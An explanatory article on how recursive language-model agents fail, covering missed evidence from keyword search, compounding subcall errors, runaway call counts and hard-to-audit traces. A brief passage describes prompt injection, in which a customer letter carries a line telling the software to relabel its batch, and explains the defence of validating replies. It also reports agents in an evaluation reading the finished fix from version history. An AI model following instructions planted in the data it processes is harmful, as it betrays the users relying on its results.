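# How Recursive Language-Model Agents Fail: Missed Evidence, Compounding Errors, Runaway Cost and Reasoning That Is Hard to Audit

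## How a recursive agent works

A recursive language-model agent is a program that answers a question by splitting it into parts, calling a language model on each part and combining the results. Often the same model does the splitting and answers the parts. Each call handles a small piece of the material, so the program can work through far more text than the model could take in at once. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a version called the Recursive Language Model, or RLM. It keeps almost all of the user's prompt out of the model's input by storing the prompt in a variable in a code session. The model then writes programs that read the prompt and call models on pieces of it. People tolerate the failures of recursive agents because the gains can be large. On a test named OOLONG-Pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone and 58.0 as an RLM with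 one level of model calls below the top-level model.

### Why split the input at all

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of a few characters each. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can attend to at a time. GPT-5's window takes up to 272,000 tokens of input, so a larger archive does not fit.

However, a model's answers get worse as its input grows, often long before the context window is full, an effect researchers call context rot. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) measured it with questions that require a model to label many short items and then count or compare the labels. Each item is easy by itself, yet most models scored below 50% once the input reached 128,000 tokens. Writing the correct label next to every item raised the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, which suggests that the main difficulty was finding the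 relevant items and adding them up. Some models failed to answer some questions at all. At 256,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned nothing for 45% of the questions.

The usual remedy is compaction, in which the system summarises the earlier text whenever the context window fills and continues from the summary. This works if the system can safely lose some early details, which it can't in a counting task.

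The alternative is to start a fresh call for each piece. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, describe this with two operations. A "call" pauses the current context and opens a new one that holds only the subtask. A "return" discards the working in the new context and adds only its answer to the old one. They prove that if S is at least the length of the input, a recursive model with an active context proportional to S can solve any problem that takes an ordinary computer up to 2^O(S) steps. A standard model would need a context of roughly that exponential length. The proof puts no limit on the number of calls or on how deeply they nest, so it shows what is possible in principle, not what a trained model will manage with limited resources. Yang and colleagues also point out that each call still needs room for whatever text it has to read. The right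 part of a long input therefore has to reach the right call, and the RLM uses code to do this.

The root is the top-level model call that receives the user's question and returns the final answer. When one model call starts another, the first is the parent and the second is its child, or subcall. Fan-out is the number of subcalls that one call starts, and recursion depth is the number of levels of subcalls the system permits below the root.

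### The RLM algorithm, line by line

A REPL (short for read-eval-print loop) is an interactive code session, like a Python shell or a Jupyter notebook. Someone enters a statement, the computer runs it and shows the output, and the variables stay in memory for the next statement. In an RLM the model enters the statements. With P for the user's prompt, the whole algorithm comes to this:

```
state ← start a REPL with prompt = P
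state ← add a function that calls a model
hist  ← [metadata about state]
repeat:
    code          ← model(hist)
    state, output ← run code in the REPL
    hist          ← hist + code + metadata about output
    if state[Final] has a value: return it
```

The first two lines load the whole prompt into a variable and give the session a function for making subcalls. The third creates the history, which is all that the root reads. The history begins with the prompt's length, a short extract from its start and instructions for accessing the rest. These take up the same space whether the prompt is ten thousand tokens long or ten million.

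The root then works in a loop. On each turn, it writes code, the session runs the code, and only a shortened form of the output, such as its length and first few lines, goes back into the history. Zhang and colleagues call this shortening the key to the design, because a root that cannot read long results has to keep them in variables and pass them to subcalls. Shortening the output also limits the number of turns. If the window holds K tokens and each turn adds c, the root gets at most K/c turns, for example 136 with a window of 272,000 tokens and turns of 2,000. The number of subcalls has no such limit, because the code in a single turn can start any number of them.

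The loop ends when the code assigns a value to the variable Final, and that value is the answer. The root model doesn't have to write the answer token by token, or even read it, so the answer can be longer than the context window. In one published run, the answer was a list of 10,731 pairs.

In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the prompt variable is named `context`, and the root makes subcalls with the function `llm_query`. It finishes by giving either a written answer or the name of a variable that holds one. The GPT-5 runs used GPT-5 as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for subcalls. At depth 0, the root has a code session but can't make subcalls. At depth 1, it can make subcalls, each of which is a plain model call that reads some text and replies without a code session of its own. From depth 2 upwards, a further function, `rlm_query`, starts a complete RLM with its own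 code session, or makes a plain call at the lowest permitted level. Extra depth raised some scores and lowered others. Wang (2026) set out to reproduce the design independently in *Think, But Don't Overthink*.

### Delegating in code and delegating in words

Many agents can run code and call other models without being RLMs. Zhang and colleagues show the difference with a second algorithm that looks much like their own. It puts the prompt directly into the model's context window, which limits the length of the input. The model also writes the final answer directly, which limits the length of the output, and it must choose and write out each subcall. To delegate 300 small jobs, this kind of agent has to write 300 instructions, which fill its window as it goes, whereas an RLM can write one `for` loop. That loop can start thirty thousand subcalls as easily as thirty, which makes RLMs attractive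 but also creates a large part of the danger.

Earlier recursive systems mostly delegated tasks through natural-language instructions. In *THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), the model pauses when it generates a special marker, and a child starts with the last line of the parent's text as its task. Only what the child prints at the end goes back to the parent. *ReDel* (Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives the root agent a tool that takes a written instruction and passes it to a child, which either does the work or splits it and delegates again. *ReDel* also logs every event and draws a graph of parents and children. From these logs, Zhu and colleagues identified two behaviors that caused failures. Agents either took on a job too large for one context or passed the job unchanged from child to child until the run hit its depth limit or timed out.

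*Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the LLM-REPL, the closest relative of the RLM. The model works in a REPL and starts a child REPL by calling a function that does not exist yet. Parent and child share no variables, so the child fetches its inputs with `get_args` and returns a result with `answer`. Liu and colleagues built the LLM-REPL for household simulations and shopping sites, where tasks are hard because they take many actions. The RLM adds the step of putting the user's own long prompt into a variable and looping over it.

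### Counting complaints in 300 letters

Suppose a company gives a depth-1 RLM 300 customer letters and asks how many are complaints. The letters total 540,000 characters, or about 135,000 tokens. They would fit in GPT-5's context window, but most models in the OOLONG tests scored under 50% on this kind of task at about this length.

The root receives the question and a note that `context` is a list of 300 strings. It writes code to print the first few lines of three letters, and finds a date, a greeting and ordinary prose. No field marks a complaint, so each letter has to be judged by its meaning. The root therefore writes a loop that takes ten letters at a time, puts them into a prompt with an instruction to label each one "complaint" or "other", calls `llm_query` and adds the reply to a list. Each of the thirty subcalls receives only the instruction and its ten letters. It can't see the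 other 290 letters, or the user's question unless the code copies it in. When the loop finishes, a line of Python counts the "complaint" labels, prints 112 and stores that number as the final answer, though the root itself has read only the openings of three letters.

This can go wrong at four points, starting with the choice of what to read. The root might save effort by searching for "complaint", "refund" and "unacceptable", and sending only the matches to subcalls. If a letter says "this is the third Saturday I have waited in for your engineer" but uses none of those words, no model reads it. This failure is informally called search myopia, meaning that the system misses relevant material because it searches only for words the model thought of. Keyword searches are common in real runs, and they often work. In one published trace, GPT-5 began by searching a thousand documents for the names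 of dishes and festivals it had guessed from the question, and it reached the right answer.

The next risk is that the root accepts wrong results from its subcalls. A subcall may label a sarcastic thank-you letter as praise, or return nine labels for ten letters, and the code will count them regardless. A subtler problem arises if the root makes an early guess, for instance that most of the complaints concern one faulty boiler, and includes it as background in the prompts of later subcalls. A subcall can then repeat the guess in its findings, which makes the guess look confirmed when it reaches the root again. People sometimes call this "recursive hallucination", meaning a false statement that calls pass to one another and treat as established. Both this and "search myopia" are loose labels rather than technical terms, and Zhang and colleagues use neither.

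The root must also decide how many calls to make. Ten letters per call gives a fan-out of 30, one letter per call gives 300, and checking every label twice more brings the total to 900. Nothing in the algorithm favours fewer calls. Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning to the instructions for Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, because without it the model made thousands of subcalls on basic tasks.

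The user sees only the final answer, "112". Anyone who wants to know which letters that covers, or which subcall labelled letter 207, needs the trace, which is the full record of the run's prompts, code, outputs and subcalls. The code must also have kept each label tied to its letter. Even then, the final answer can differ from the one the agent worked out. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder built up a list of answers in a variable and redid the work several times, but its root then wrote out a different, incorrect answer instead of returning the list.

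### The benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues argue that how much text a model can handle depends on the task, so they chose benchmarks in which the work grows at different rates as the input gets longer. For example, finding the one customer letter that quotes a given order number involves one relevant letter, however many letters there are. Doubling the number of letters doubles the work of counting complaints. Listing every pair of customers with the same grievance means considering 44,850 pairs for 300 letters and 179,700 for 600, about four times as many.

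| Benchmark | What the system has to do | How the work grows | Size in the RLM tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | Find one phrase or number in unrelated text | Constant | 50 tasks, 8,000 to 1 million tokens |
| OOLONG | Label general-knowledge questions by type and compare the totals | Linear | 50 tasks, 131,000 tokens |
| OOLONG-Pairs | List all pairs of users whose questions meet a condition | Quadratic | 20 tasks, 32,000 tokens |
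| BrowseComp-Plus | Piece together an answer from several of 1,000 documents | Constant number of relevant documents | 150 tasks, 6 to 11 million tokens |
| LongBench-v2 CodeQA | Answer a multiple-choice question about a code repository | Fixed number of relevant files | 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens |
| LongCoT-mini | Solve a short problem through many dependent steps | With the reasoning; the input stays short | Five subject areas |

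The score on OOLONG-Pairs is an F1 score, which is high only if the system lists most of the correct pairs and few wrong ones. The number of pairs to consider grows quadratically with input length, but the number of model calls may not. In the Qwen3-Coder run above, subcalls labelled the questions in batches and ordinary code then formed the pairs. The OOLONG questions in these tests suit an RLM rather well. Bertsch and colleagues note that a system could in theory solve their synthetic tasks by labelling each item separately and adding up the labels, which is more or less what an RLM does.

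LongCoT-mini tests long chains of reasoning rather than long inputs. It is a smaller set drawn from the 2,500 problems in *LongCoT* (Motwani, Nichols and colleagues, 2026), which cover chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. The problems are designed so that each step is manageable but the chain of steps is very long. GPT-5.2 on its own solved 38.7% of LongCoT-mini, compared with 50.6% as a depth-1 RLM. The effect varied widely by subject, with chess rising from 36.6% to 93.0% and mathematics falling from 26.0% to 5.6%. With written hints on how to split up the problems, the RLM reached 65.6% overall and 32.0% in mathematics.

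How much of the gain comes from recursion varies just as widely. On OOLONG-Pairs, an RLM without subcalls scored 43.9, so most of the gain from 0.1 to 58.0 came from putting the prompt in a code session. On OOLONG, the RLM scored 36.0 without subcalls, below the 44.0 of GPT-5 alone, and 56.0 with them. Subcalls mattered much less on BrowseComp-Plus, where a few documents are enough to answer the question. The RLM scored 88.0 there without subcalls and 91.3 with them. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that read the documents from a file, scored slightly higher than both, at 94.0, but only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs. The case for subcalls is therefore strongest where the answer depends on nearly every line of the input and a model has to judge what each line means.

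## Why keyword search misses the evidence that matters

A subcall can reason only about the text that the root's code puts into its prompt. If the input is too large to send in full, the root has to choose what to send, and it often chooses by keyword. It writes a few lines of Python that work like grep, a standard command-line program that prints every line containing a given pattern. The pattern can be a plain word or a regular expression, which can match several spellings at once, as `refund(s|ed)?` does. Zhang and colleagues frequently saw RLMs filter their input this way. Filtering saves a lot of money, but text that the search misses never reaches a subcall, so better reasoning in the subcalls can't recover it.

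### Four places to lose a passage

The model guesses search terms, runs the search, reads a limited number of results and decides which documents to open. It can miss the right passage at any of these steps.

The model often guesses its search terms before it has read anything except the question and the opening lines of the input. It takes some terms from the question and others from what it learned in training. If a user asks which supplier caused a delay and the model guesses a particular one, it will search for that name and may get hundreds of hits, all about the wrong company.

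Even when the model knows what to look for, it may search for words that the source doesn't use. The NoLiMa benchmark (short for "no literal matching") isolates this problem. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. A grep for "Dresden" finds nothing, and synonyms wouldn't help, because connecting the two requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden.

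Even models that read the whole text struggle on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, got 36.7% right with 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2% with 32,000. On a more ordinary question-answering test, its accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. A model can therefore miss a passage it has read if the passage shares no words with the question and is surrounded by a lot of other text. This is a reason to give each subcall a short piece of text, though larger models may cope better with long ones.

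Keyword search can also miss evidence that contains the keyword, because code that collects matches often stops after a fixed number, and the RLM then shortens whatever the code prints. Suppose a word occurs in 200 passages, only one of which matters, and the code keeps the first five. If the passages are in random order, the chance of keeping the right one is 5/200, or 2.5%.

Search tools that rank their results reduce this risk. BM25, a common ranking formula, scores each document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. But limiting the number of results can still lower an agent's performance. In *SAGE* (2026), a research agent called DR Tulu used BM25 to search a collection of PDFs. Raising the number of results per search from five to ten increased its average score from 75.8 to 81.2 on one type of question and from 25.5 to 30.7 on another.

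Finally, the model may find something plausible and stop. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined runs in which coding agents found few of the files they needed to change. The agents settled on a wrong file early and kept editing it, though the search may well have returned the right file too. A plausible wrong hit gives the root no reason to try other words, as an empty result would.

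### A caller that grep can't see

Programs provide clear examples, because code can call a function without containing its name. Suppose some customers of an online shop are getting their refunds twice, and the owner gives an RLM the shop's code and asks why. Three of the files look like this:

```
# billing/refunds.py
def handle_refund(order):
    send_money(order.customer, order.total)

# admin/tools.py
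from billing.refunds import handle_refund

def refund_by_hand(order):
    handle_refund(order)

# events/dispatch.py
from billing import refunds

def dispatch(event, order):
    handler = getattr(refunds, "handle_" + event["type"])
    handler(order)
```

The root decides to find out what calls `handle_refund`, so it searches every file for the name:

```
for path, text in context.items():
    for line in text.splitlines():
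        if re.search(r"\bhandle_refund\b", line):
            print(path, line)
```

The search prints three lines: the definition, and the import and the call in `admin/tools.py`. The only caller appears to be the tool that staff use to make refunds by hand. The root sends that file to a subcall, which correctly reports that nothing stops a staff member from clicking twice. The root then concludes that the staff are at fault.

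The real cause is in `events/dispatch.py`. The shop's payment provider sends a message of type "refund", and sends it again if it doesn't get a quick reply. For each message, the code joins "handle_" to "refund" and calls the function with that name. The name `handle_refund` is put together only while the program is running, so a search of the source code for it doesn't find this call. The subcall couldn't have noticed the mistake because it never received this file. A search for `getattr` or `refunds` would have found the file, but the root already had what looked like a complete list of callers.

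Renaming causes a similar problem. If another file contains `from billing.refunds import handle_refund as pay_back`, a grep for `handle_refund` finds that line but not the calls to `pay_back`. Configuration files can hide connections too. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a single timeout setting that affects a database connection pool, a circuit breaker and a load balancer, each in a different module. An engineer would trace the setting from one module to the next, but an agent with only grep has to work out a new search for every link.

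### Four lookups in a row

Many questions need several searches, each of which depends on the one before. To find who won a contest at a festival, an agent may have to identify the festival, the right year, the contest and then the winner. If it finds what it needs 80% of the time at each step, its chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. To answer 80% of such questions, it would need to get each step right about 95% of the time.

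This assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently and that the agent tries each one only once. If a second search with new terms recovers half of the misses, each step rises to 90% and the whole chain to 66%. If the second search were as good as the first and independent of it, each step would rise to 96% and the chain to 85%. In practice it won't be fully independent, because the same model generates the new terms and has the same gaps in its knowledge.

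The calculation can also be too pessimistic, since one document sometimes contains the answers to several steps. This happened in the most detailed published example of an RLM search.

### How GPT-5 answered query 74

Query 74 of BrowseComp-Plus asks who won the beauty pageant at the thirteenth edition of a township celebration named after a stew. The query doesn't name the stew, the town or the country. It describes a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment, and says the township first held the celebration between 1995 and 2005. GPT-5, running as an RLM, had to find the answer in 1,000 documents totalling 8.3 million tokens.

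Its first piece of code searched for nine terms. "Beauty pageant" came straight from the question, and "festival" and "Miss" were obvious additions. The other six were "dinengdeng", "pinakbet", "bagoong", "Agoo", "La Union" and "Dinengdeng Festival". These refer to Filipino food and places, and none appears in the question. GPT-5 had apparently recognised the stew from its training.

The code kept up to five matches for each term, with 400 characters of text on either side. One match came from the seventh document in the list, so the root gave that text to a subcall, which named Maria Dalmacio. The root checked this answer, which was correct, with two more subcalls before returning it. The run cost $0.079, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read all the documents for a question like this would cost $1.50 to $2.75.

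If GPT-5 had guessed only pinakbet, the wrong dish, it would still have had the general terms, but the limit of five matches per term makes these much less useful than they look. The code ignores capital letters and matches parts of words, so "Miss" also finds "mission" and "permission". All five matches for "Miss" could come from the first few documents, and so could those for "festival". Since the article was seventh in the list, a search for one of these terms might have found it anyway. If it had been seven-hundredth, only "beauty pageant" would have had much chance of finding it.

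If the search had found nothing useful, GPT-5 could have tried again with other terms. A more dangerous result would have been an article about a different town's festival that also had a pageant. One of the two checks involved rereading the article to test whether it described the thirteenth year, which might have exposed a mismatch. The other only shortened the winner's name. Neither check used a second document, so they could confirm what the article said but couldn't find a better article.

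The test also made a lucky guess more likely to succeed, because Zhang and colleagues made sure that the 1,000 documents included the relevant ones and picked the rest at random. According to *CORE* (2026), the full BrowseComp-Plus collection has 100,195 documents, including "hard negatives", which resemble the relevant documents but don't answer the question. An agent searching the full collection therefore has many more chances to stop at the wrong festival.

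### Counting by keyword

The answer to Query 74 depended on only one article, but keywords are a much poorer substitute for reading when the answer depends on nearly every line. On OOLONG, GPT-5's score as an RLM fell from 56.0 to 36.0 when it couldn't make subcalls.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model without subcalls has to fall back on keyword heuristics. For example, to label each OOLONG question by type, a program that can't call a model might treat "who" as a sign that the answer is a person and "how many" as a sign that it is a number.

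Such rules fail on questions like "What is the current unemployment rate in the U.S.?", where the answer is a number but "how many" doesn't appear. Another item begins "Name the child left on a doorstep"; its answer is a person, but it doesn't contain "who". If the rules miss more questions about people than about numbers, they can reverse the answer to which type is more common. A subcall that reads the items doesn't need these keywords to classify them.

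The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than a 20-point gap suggests. The runs that Zhang and colleagues cite for it used Qwen3-Coder, which gained only 4.5 points from subcalls, from 43.5 to 48.0. The instructions for the version with subcalls also included examples of dividing a text and asking a model about each piece, while those for the version without them included examples of searching for the words "magic" and "number". In a separate test on OOLONG, Zhang and colleagues found that worked examples in the instructions greatly improved the score, even when they were unrelated to the task. Part of the gap may therefore come from the examples rather than the lack of subcalls.

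### Grep against embeddings and code graphs

The main alternative to matching words is embedding search. A model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search then returns the pieces whose numbers are closest to the query's. This can connect "refund" with "money back", but it requires processing the whole collection in advance and updating the index when the collection changes. Another option for code is dependency-graph search, which follows links such as imports, function calls and inheritance between classes.

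Keyword search found few of the necessary documents in the first comparison on BrowseComp-Plus. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) used each full question as the query and measured the share of necessary documents returned. The keyword method, BM25, returned 1.2% of them in its top five results, and the embedding model Qwen3-Embed-8B returned 14.5%. In the top 1,000, BM25 returned 13.7% and the embedding model 76.7%. The questions avoid naming the things they ask about, so they share few distinctive words with the answers.

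An agent can also write its own queries instead of searching with the full question, and this can reverse the result. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026), gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote its own queries to search short passages and could open the full documents. It answered 54.2% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 40.4% with Qwen3-Embed-8B. Models tend to write short queries full of names, which suits BM25. But BM25 did poorly at its usual settings when it ranked whole documents instead of short passages.

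*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the search engine with a terminal. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the BrowseComp-Plus files directly, using grep and other basic commands. Accuracy rose from 69.0% with Qwen3-Embed-8B retrieval to 80.0%, and the cost of the evaluation fell from $1,440 to $1,016. Both versions used the same model, so the search method probably explains most of the difference.

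However, the grep version did not win mainly by finding more of the relevant documents. It often won even when the embedding version had found some or all of them, because it could look up exact details inside a document and use them in its next search. The result shows that grep is good for working with evidence, but not that it finds evidence that shares no words with the query.

Xue and colleagues studied the same question in code. They collected 1,265 descriptions of real changes to ten Python projects and measured how well each method found the files those changes edited. Their measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right files are nearer the top of the first ten results. On carefully written problem descriptions, the main embedding model led BM25 by 0.121 when BM25 searched files in 1,000-character pieces. When BM25 searched whole files, the lead shrank to 0.034,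 which was too small to distinguish from chance. On the rougher text that programmers submit with their changes, embeddings kept a lead of 0.059 to 0.125.

Two of their examples show why neither BM25 nor the embedding model always wins. The description "simplify_regexp doesn't replace trailing groups" contains a function name, and BM25 scored 1.00 on it while the embedding model scored 0.33. The description "Skipped DB cache deletion when culling offset is zero" names nothing in the code, and the embedding model scored 1.00 on it while BM25 scored 0.

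The differences nearly disappeared when an agent did the searching. Xue and colleagues gave the same model 96 tasks with different search tools and checked whether it edited exactly the right files. It did so on 13.5% of tasks with an ordinary terminal, 16.7% with BM25 and 14.6% with embeddings, and none of these differences was statistically clear. Changing the model had a much larger effect. On a subset of 30 tasks, success ranged from 3.3% with Google's Gemma-4-31B to 30.0% with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

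An earlier version of this experiment made the terminal look far better, but Xue and colleagues found that the agents had read the finished fix in the project's version history in 8 of 30 runs. Removing the history cut the terminal's success rate from 33.3% to 13.3%. Anyone who compares grep with other tools on past software changes needs to make sure the agents can't read the fix.

Results for dependency graphs are mixed. *LocAgent* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) turned codebases into graphs whose links an agent could follow between files, classes and functions, and reported large improvements in finding the right code. Lin and colleagues later compared LocAgent with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which relies on grep, using the same model and limits for both on 274 bug-fixing tasks. Codex's top five guesses included every function that needed changing on 83.2% of tasks, compared with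 59.5% for LocAgent.

This test compared two complete agents, so it doesn't show that the graph itself was a handicap. Lin and colleagues also found that Codex failed in a way a graph might prevent. It would reach the right file but stop at a function call instead of going on to the internal function that needed the fix.

Embedding search worked best in *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), which tested agents on filling in missing parts of research code. Agents passed 41.7% of the tests with embedding search, 36.1% when they looked for the relevant code themselves and 33.3% with a method that used the code's syntax tree.

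These experiments don't show that embeddings are generally better than grep, or the reverse. A single keyword search is weak when the query and the source share few words, but a capable agent can make up much of the difference by searching repeatedly. Most of these tasks also depend on only a few documents or files, so the results provide little evidence about questions like those in OOLONG, where the answer depends on every item and any search that returns a short list will miss most of the evidence.

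### Why agents keep using grep

Grep has practical advantages that accuracy scores don't capture. A search for an order number or an error code returns only exact matches. An empty result proves that the string isn't in the files searched, whereas embedding search always returns the nearest text, however dissimilar it is.

Grep needs no index either, so an agent can use it on files it has never seen before. It always searches the current version of the files, which matters when the agent is changing code as it works. Searches are also quick to repeat, so an agent can search for a name, find an unfamiliar term beside it and then search for that term.

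These advantages are especially strong for an RLM, because the user may supply a new input with every question, and an index is rarely worth building for an archive that will be used once. The sensible response to search myopia is therefore to keep grep and add a method that finds what it misses.

### Remedies and what they cost

The cheapest addition is query expansion, where a model adds search terms before the search. Xue and colleagues asked a model to read each description and suggest function names, file names and error messages that the code might contain. Adding these to the query raised BM25's score by 0.11 to 0.19, enough to match or pass the main embedding model in all four sets of Python queries. The gain came from the likely names, as descriptive phrases without them had almost no effect. Asking a model for synonyms may therefore do little for code search.

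Query expansion takes one model call per search. With a small model, each call took about 1.5 seconds, while building an embedding index for Django, a large web framework, took about four minutes, so the index is faster overall after roughly 158 searches. The expanded search terms are still guesses, and they may have been good because the model had seen these public projects in training. Query expansion could work less well on a company's private code.

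Following imports would have solved the refund problem, because a list of every file that imports from `billing` includes `events/dispatch.py`, whatever names that file uses. A call graph might not have worked, since a program that analyses code without running it can't always tell which function a string will name.

Lin and colleagues first gave Codex this kind of information through a separate tool, but in a pilot on 20 tasks Codex rarely used it and kept using grep. They then wrote the links into the source files as comments, so that grep would print them alongside the code. This raised the share of tasks on which Codex found all the right functions by 2.2 percentage points, but also increased input tokens by about 10%. In large projects the comments can fill up the search results, because the name of a popular function appears beside every piece of code that calls it.

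Hybrid search runs a keyword search and an embedding search and merges the two lists. A common method is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each document this score:

```
score = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank)
```

A file ranked third in both lists scores 0.032, higher than the 0.026 for a file ranked first in one and fortieth in the other. On 539 queries that Xue and colleagues held out for a final test, fusion scored 0.551 and embeddings alone scored 0.533. The gain is modest, and hybrid search needs an embedding index. Choosing the better method for each query would gain more in theory, but Xue and colleagues built about 30 systems to do this, and the best was not clearly better than always using fusion.

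Expansion and fusion both bring in more text, including passages that look relevant but aren't. *UNREAL* (2026) describes a test on NoLiMa in which the right passage was always present. Adding passages that a search had returned lowered scores more than adding the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as more were added. A recursive agent can limit this problem by giving each candidate passage to a separate subcall, so that the misleading ones aren't in the same prompt as the right one.

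In a full semantic pass, subcalls read everything, so there is no selection step, but the cost rises with the length of the input. This is the natural choice for counting tasks, but for a question like query 74 it means paying to read hundreds of irrelevant documents. Reading a random sample of the documents that the keyword search rejected is a useful compromise. Suppose the search picks out 80 of 300 customer letters as possible complaints. If subcalls read a random 44 of the other 220 and find six complaints, the search has probably missed about 30 in total, and the agent should read the rest.

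The agent can at least report what it didn't read. In the query 74 run, the root saw extracts from several documents, but its subcalls read only one of the 1,000. A line of code could print the number of documents read next to the answer, so the user could decide whether one was enough.

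## How a wrong hypothesis grows as it passes between calls

A recursive agent can find the right passages and still reach a false conclusion, because each call has to rely on the other calls' statements largely without checking them. In recursive hallucination, a guess returns to the root call looking confirmed. This can happen even when every call responds reasonably to the text it receives.

### A guess about boilers

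Suppose the company with 300 customer letters asks what most of its complaints are about. The root prints three letters, and two of them blame a boiler called the B20. It then sends the letters to subcalls in batches of ten:

```
note = "Many customers have a faulty B20 boiler. "
ask  = "Do these letters show the B20 fault? Answer yes or no.\n"
votes = []
for batch in batches:
    votes.append(llm_query(note + ask + batch))
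```

One batch has a letter from a woman whose house has been cold for a week, but she doesn't say which boiler she owns. With a neutral question, a subcall would probably answer that her heating had failed for an unknown reason. With the note, the natural reply is "yes". If 21 of the 30 batches include a letter about a cold house, the root may collect 21 votes for its guess and tell the company that the B20 causes most of its complaints. The guess started with two letters that named the B20, and the votes don't show that any other letter did.

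The subcall can't check the note, because it receives only ten letters and the note could be a summary of the other 290. Even if none of the ten mentions a boiler, that doesn't refute a claim about "many customers".

The yes-or-no format then hides any uncertainty. The subcall may have reasoned that the letter names no boiler but the symptoms fit. The root receives only "yes", and its code counts an uncertain answer the same as a confident one.

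The instructions that Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 contain a mild version of the same problem. In one worked example, the model reads a Harry Potter novel section by section to find out whether Gryffindor won the House Cup because they led. The prompt for the last section begins "So far you know that" and inserts notes from earlier subcalls. A reader of a long book needs such notes, but "you know" presents an earlier subcall's guess as if it were a fact from the book. In the novel, Gryffindor trails until the headmaster awards extra points at the final feast, so notes from earlier chapters could easily suggest the wrong answer.

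### Errors that start elsewhere

The root may write a neutral prompt and still accept a false answer. Suppose a customer writes, "I was told in March that my refund had gone through, but I have never seen it." A subcall returns "refunded: March", and the root stores that in a table. In a later prompt, the root tells another subcall that this customer received her refund in March and asks whether her second letter is reasonable. The second subcall then starts from a false premise that came from the first subcall's answer.

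The parent often lacks the information needed to detect an error in a child's answer. In the basic design of Yang and colleagues, the parent's context after a return contains the child's answer but no longer contains the question that was sent. They describe a variant that keeps the question in the parent's context, and another that gives every child the original problem. An RLM's root keeps its own code in context, so the question is usually still available, but the text that the answer came from may never have been in that context.

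A bad division of the work can produce a wrong answer even if every subcall is right. To find customers who complained twice, the root might sort the letters by date, divide them into batches of ten and have a subcall check each batch for repeat customers. If a customer wrote in January and again in June, the two letters fall into different batches. Both subcalls correctly return "no", so checking their replies would not reveal the error. The root should have grouped the letters by customer first.

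In the OOLONG test where they varied the worked examples, Zhang and colleagues also classified the first way the root tried to divide each task. RLMs often recovered from a bad first attempt, but the first attempt still mattered for the overall score. The examples that improved the first attempt could also have improved everything after it, so the test can't show how much a bad first attempt lowers the score by itself.

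The false statement may also be deliberate. A letter can contain a line telling software to label the whole batch "other". The subcall receives its real instructions and the letters as a single text, so it may follow the line in the letter instead. Maloyan (2026) points out in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that hostile text that enters an agent's context through a tool call can take control of the agent. A subcall at depth 1 can only return text, so it can do harm only through what the root does with the reply, but a child with its own code session can also run code.

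The root's code can reject any reply that isn't a list of ten permitted labels. This stops the hostile line from travelling further up, but ten wrong labels would still pass.

### One error in a hundred calls

If an agent makes n calls, each goes wrong with probability p, and any single error ruins the answer, the chance of failure is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each call independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 100 calls is about 63%. Reducing that chance to 10% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per call.

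The formula, like the calculation for four lookups in a row, assumes that errors are independent and never repaired. Real errors often cluster, for example when the same badly worded note goes into every prompt. Clustering lowers the share of runs that fail, because the same number of errors falls on fewer runs. If all 100 calls went wrong together or not at all, only 1% of runs would fail. But in those runs every call would give the same wrong answer, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

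### Eleven hits and one real match

When an agent searches many pieces of text for one fact, false matches can outnumber true ones. Suppose it splits an archive into 1,000 chunks, only one of which contains the answer, and sends each chunk to a subcall. If a subcall recognises the right chunk 95% of the time and wrongly reports a match in 1% of the others, the search returns an average of 0.95 true matches and about 10 false ones (999 × 0.01), so only about 9% of the reported matches are real.

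With a 1% false-alarm rate, a thousand subcalls produce about ten false hits alongside the one real one. The root should therefore send all eleven or so to a second check instead of accepting the first plausible hit. If the second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first check's, about 90% of the hits that pass both are real. The second round adds only about eleven calls to the first thousand.

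However, if the second check sends the same chunk to the same model with the same prompt, the model may well make the same mistake. A chunk about a different festival's beauty pageant would look like a match both times. In the worst case, all the false hits pass again and the figure stays at 9%.

### Four checks that count as one

How much should repeated agreement raise confidence in a guess? Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. A check supports it three times as often when it is true as when it is false, for example 90% of the time against 30%. This ratio of 3 is the check's likelihood ratio. Each supportive result multiplies the odds by 3, provided that the checks are independent:

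| Supportive checks | Odds | Chance that the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |

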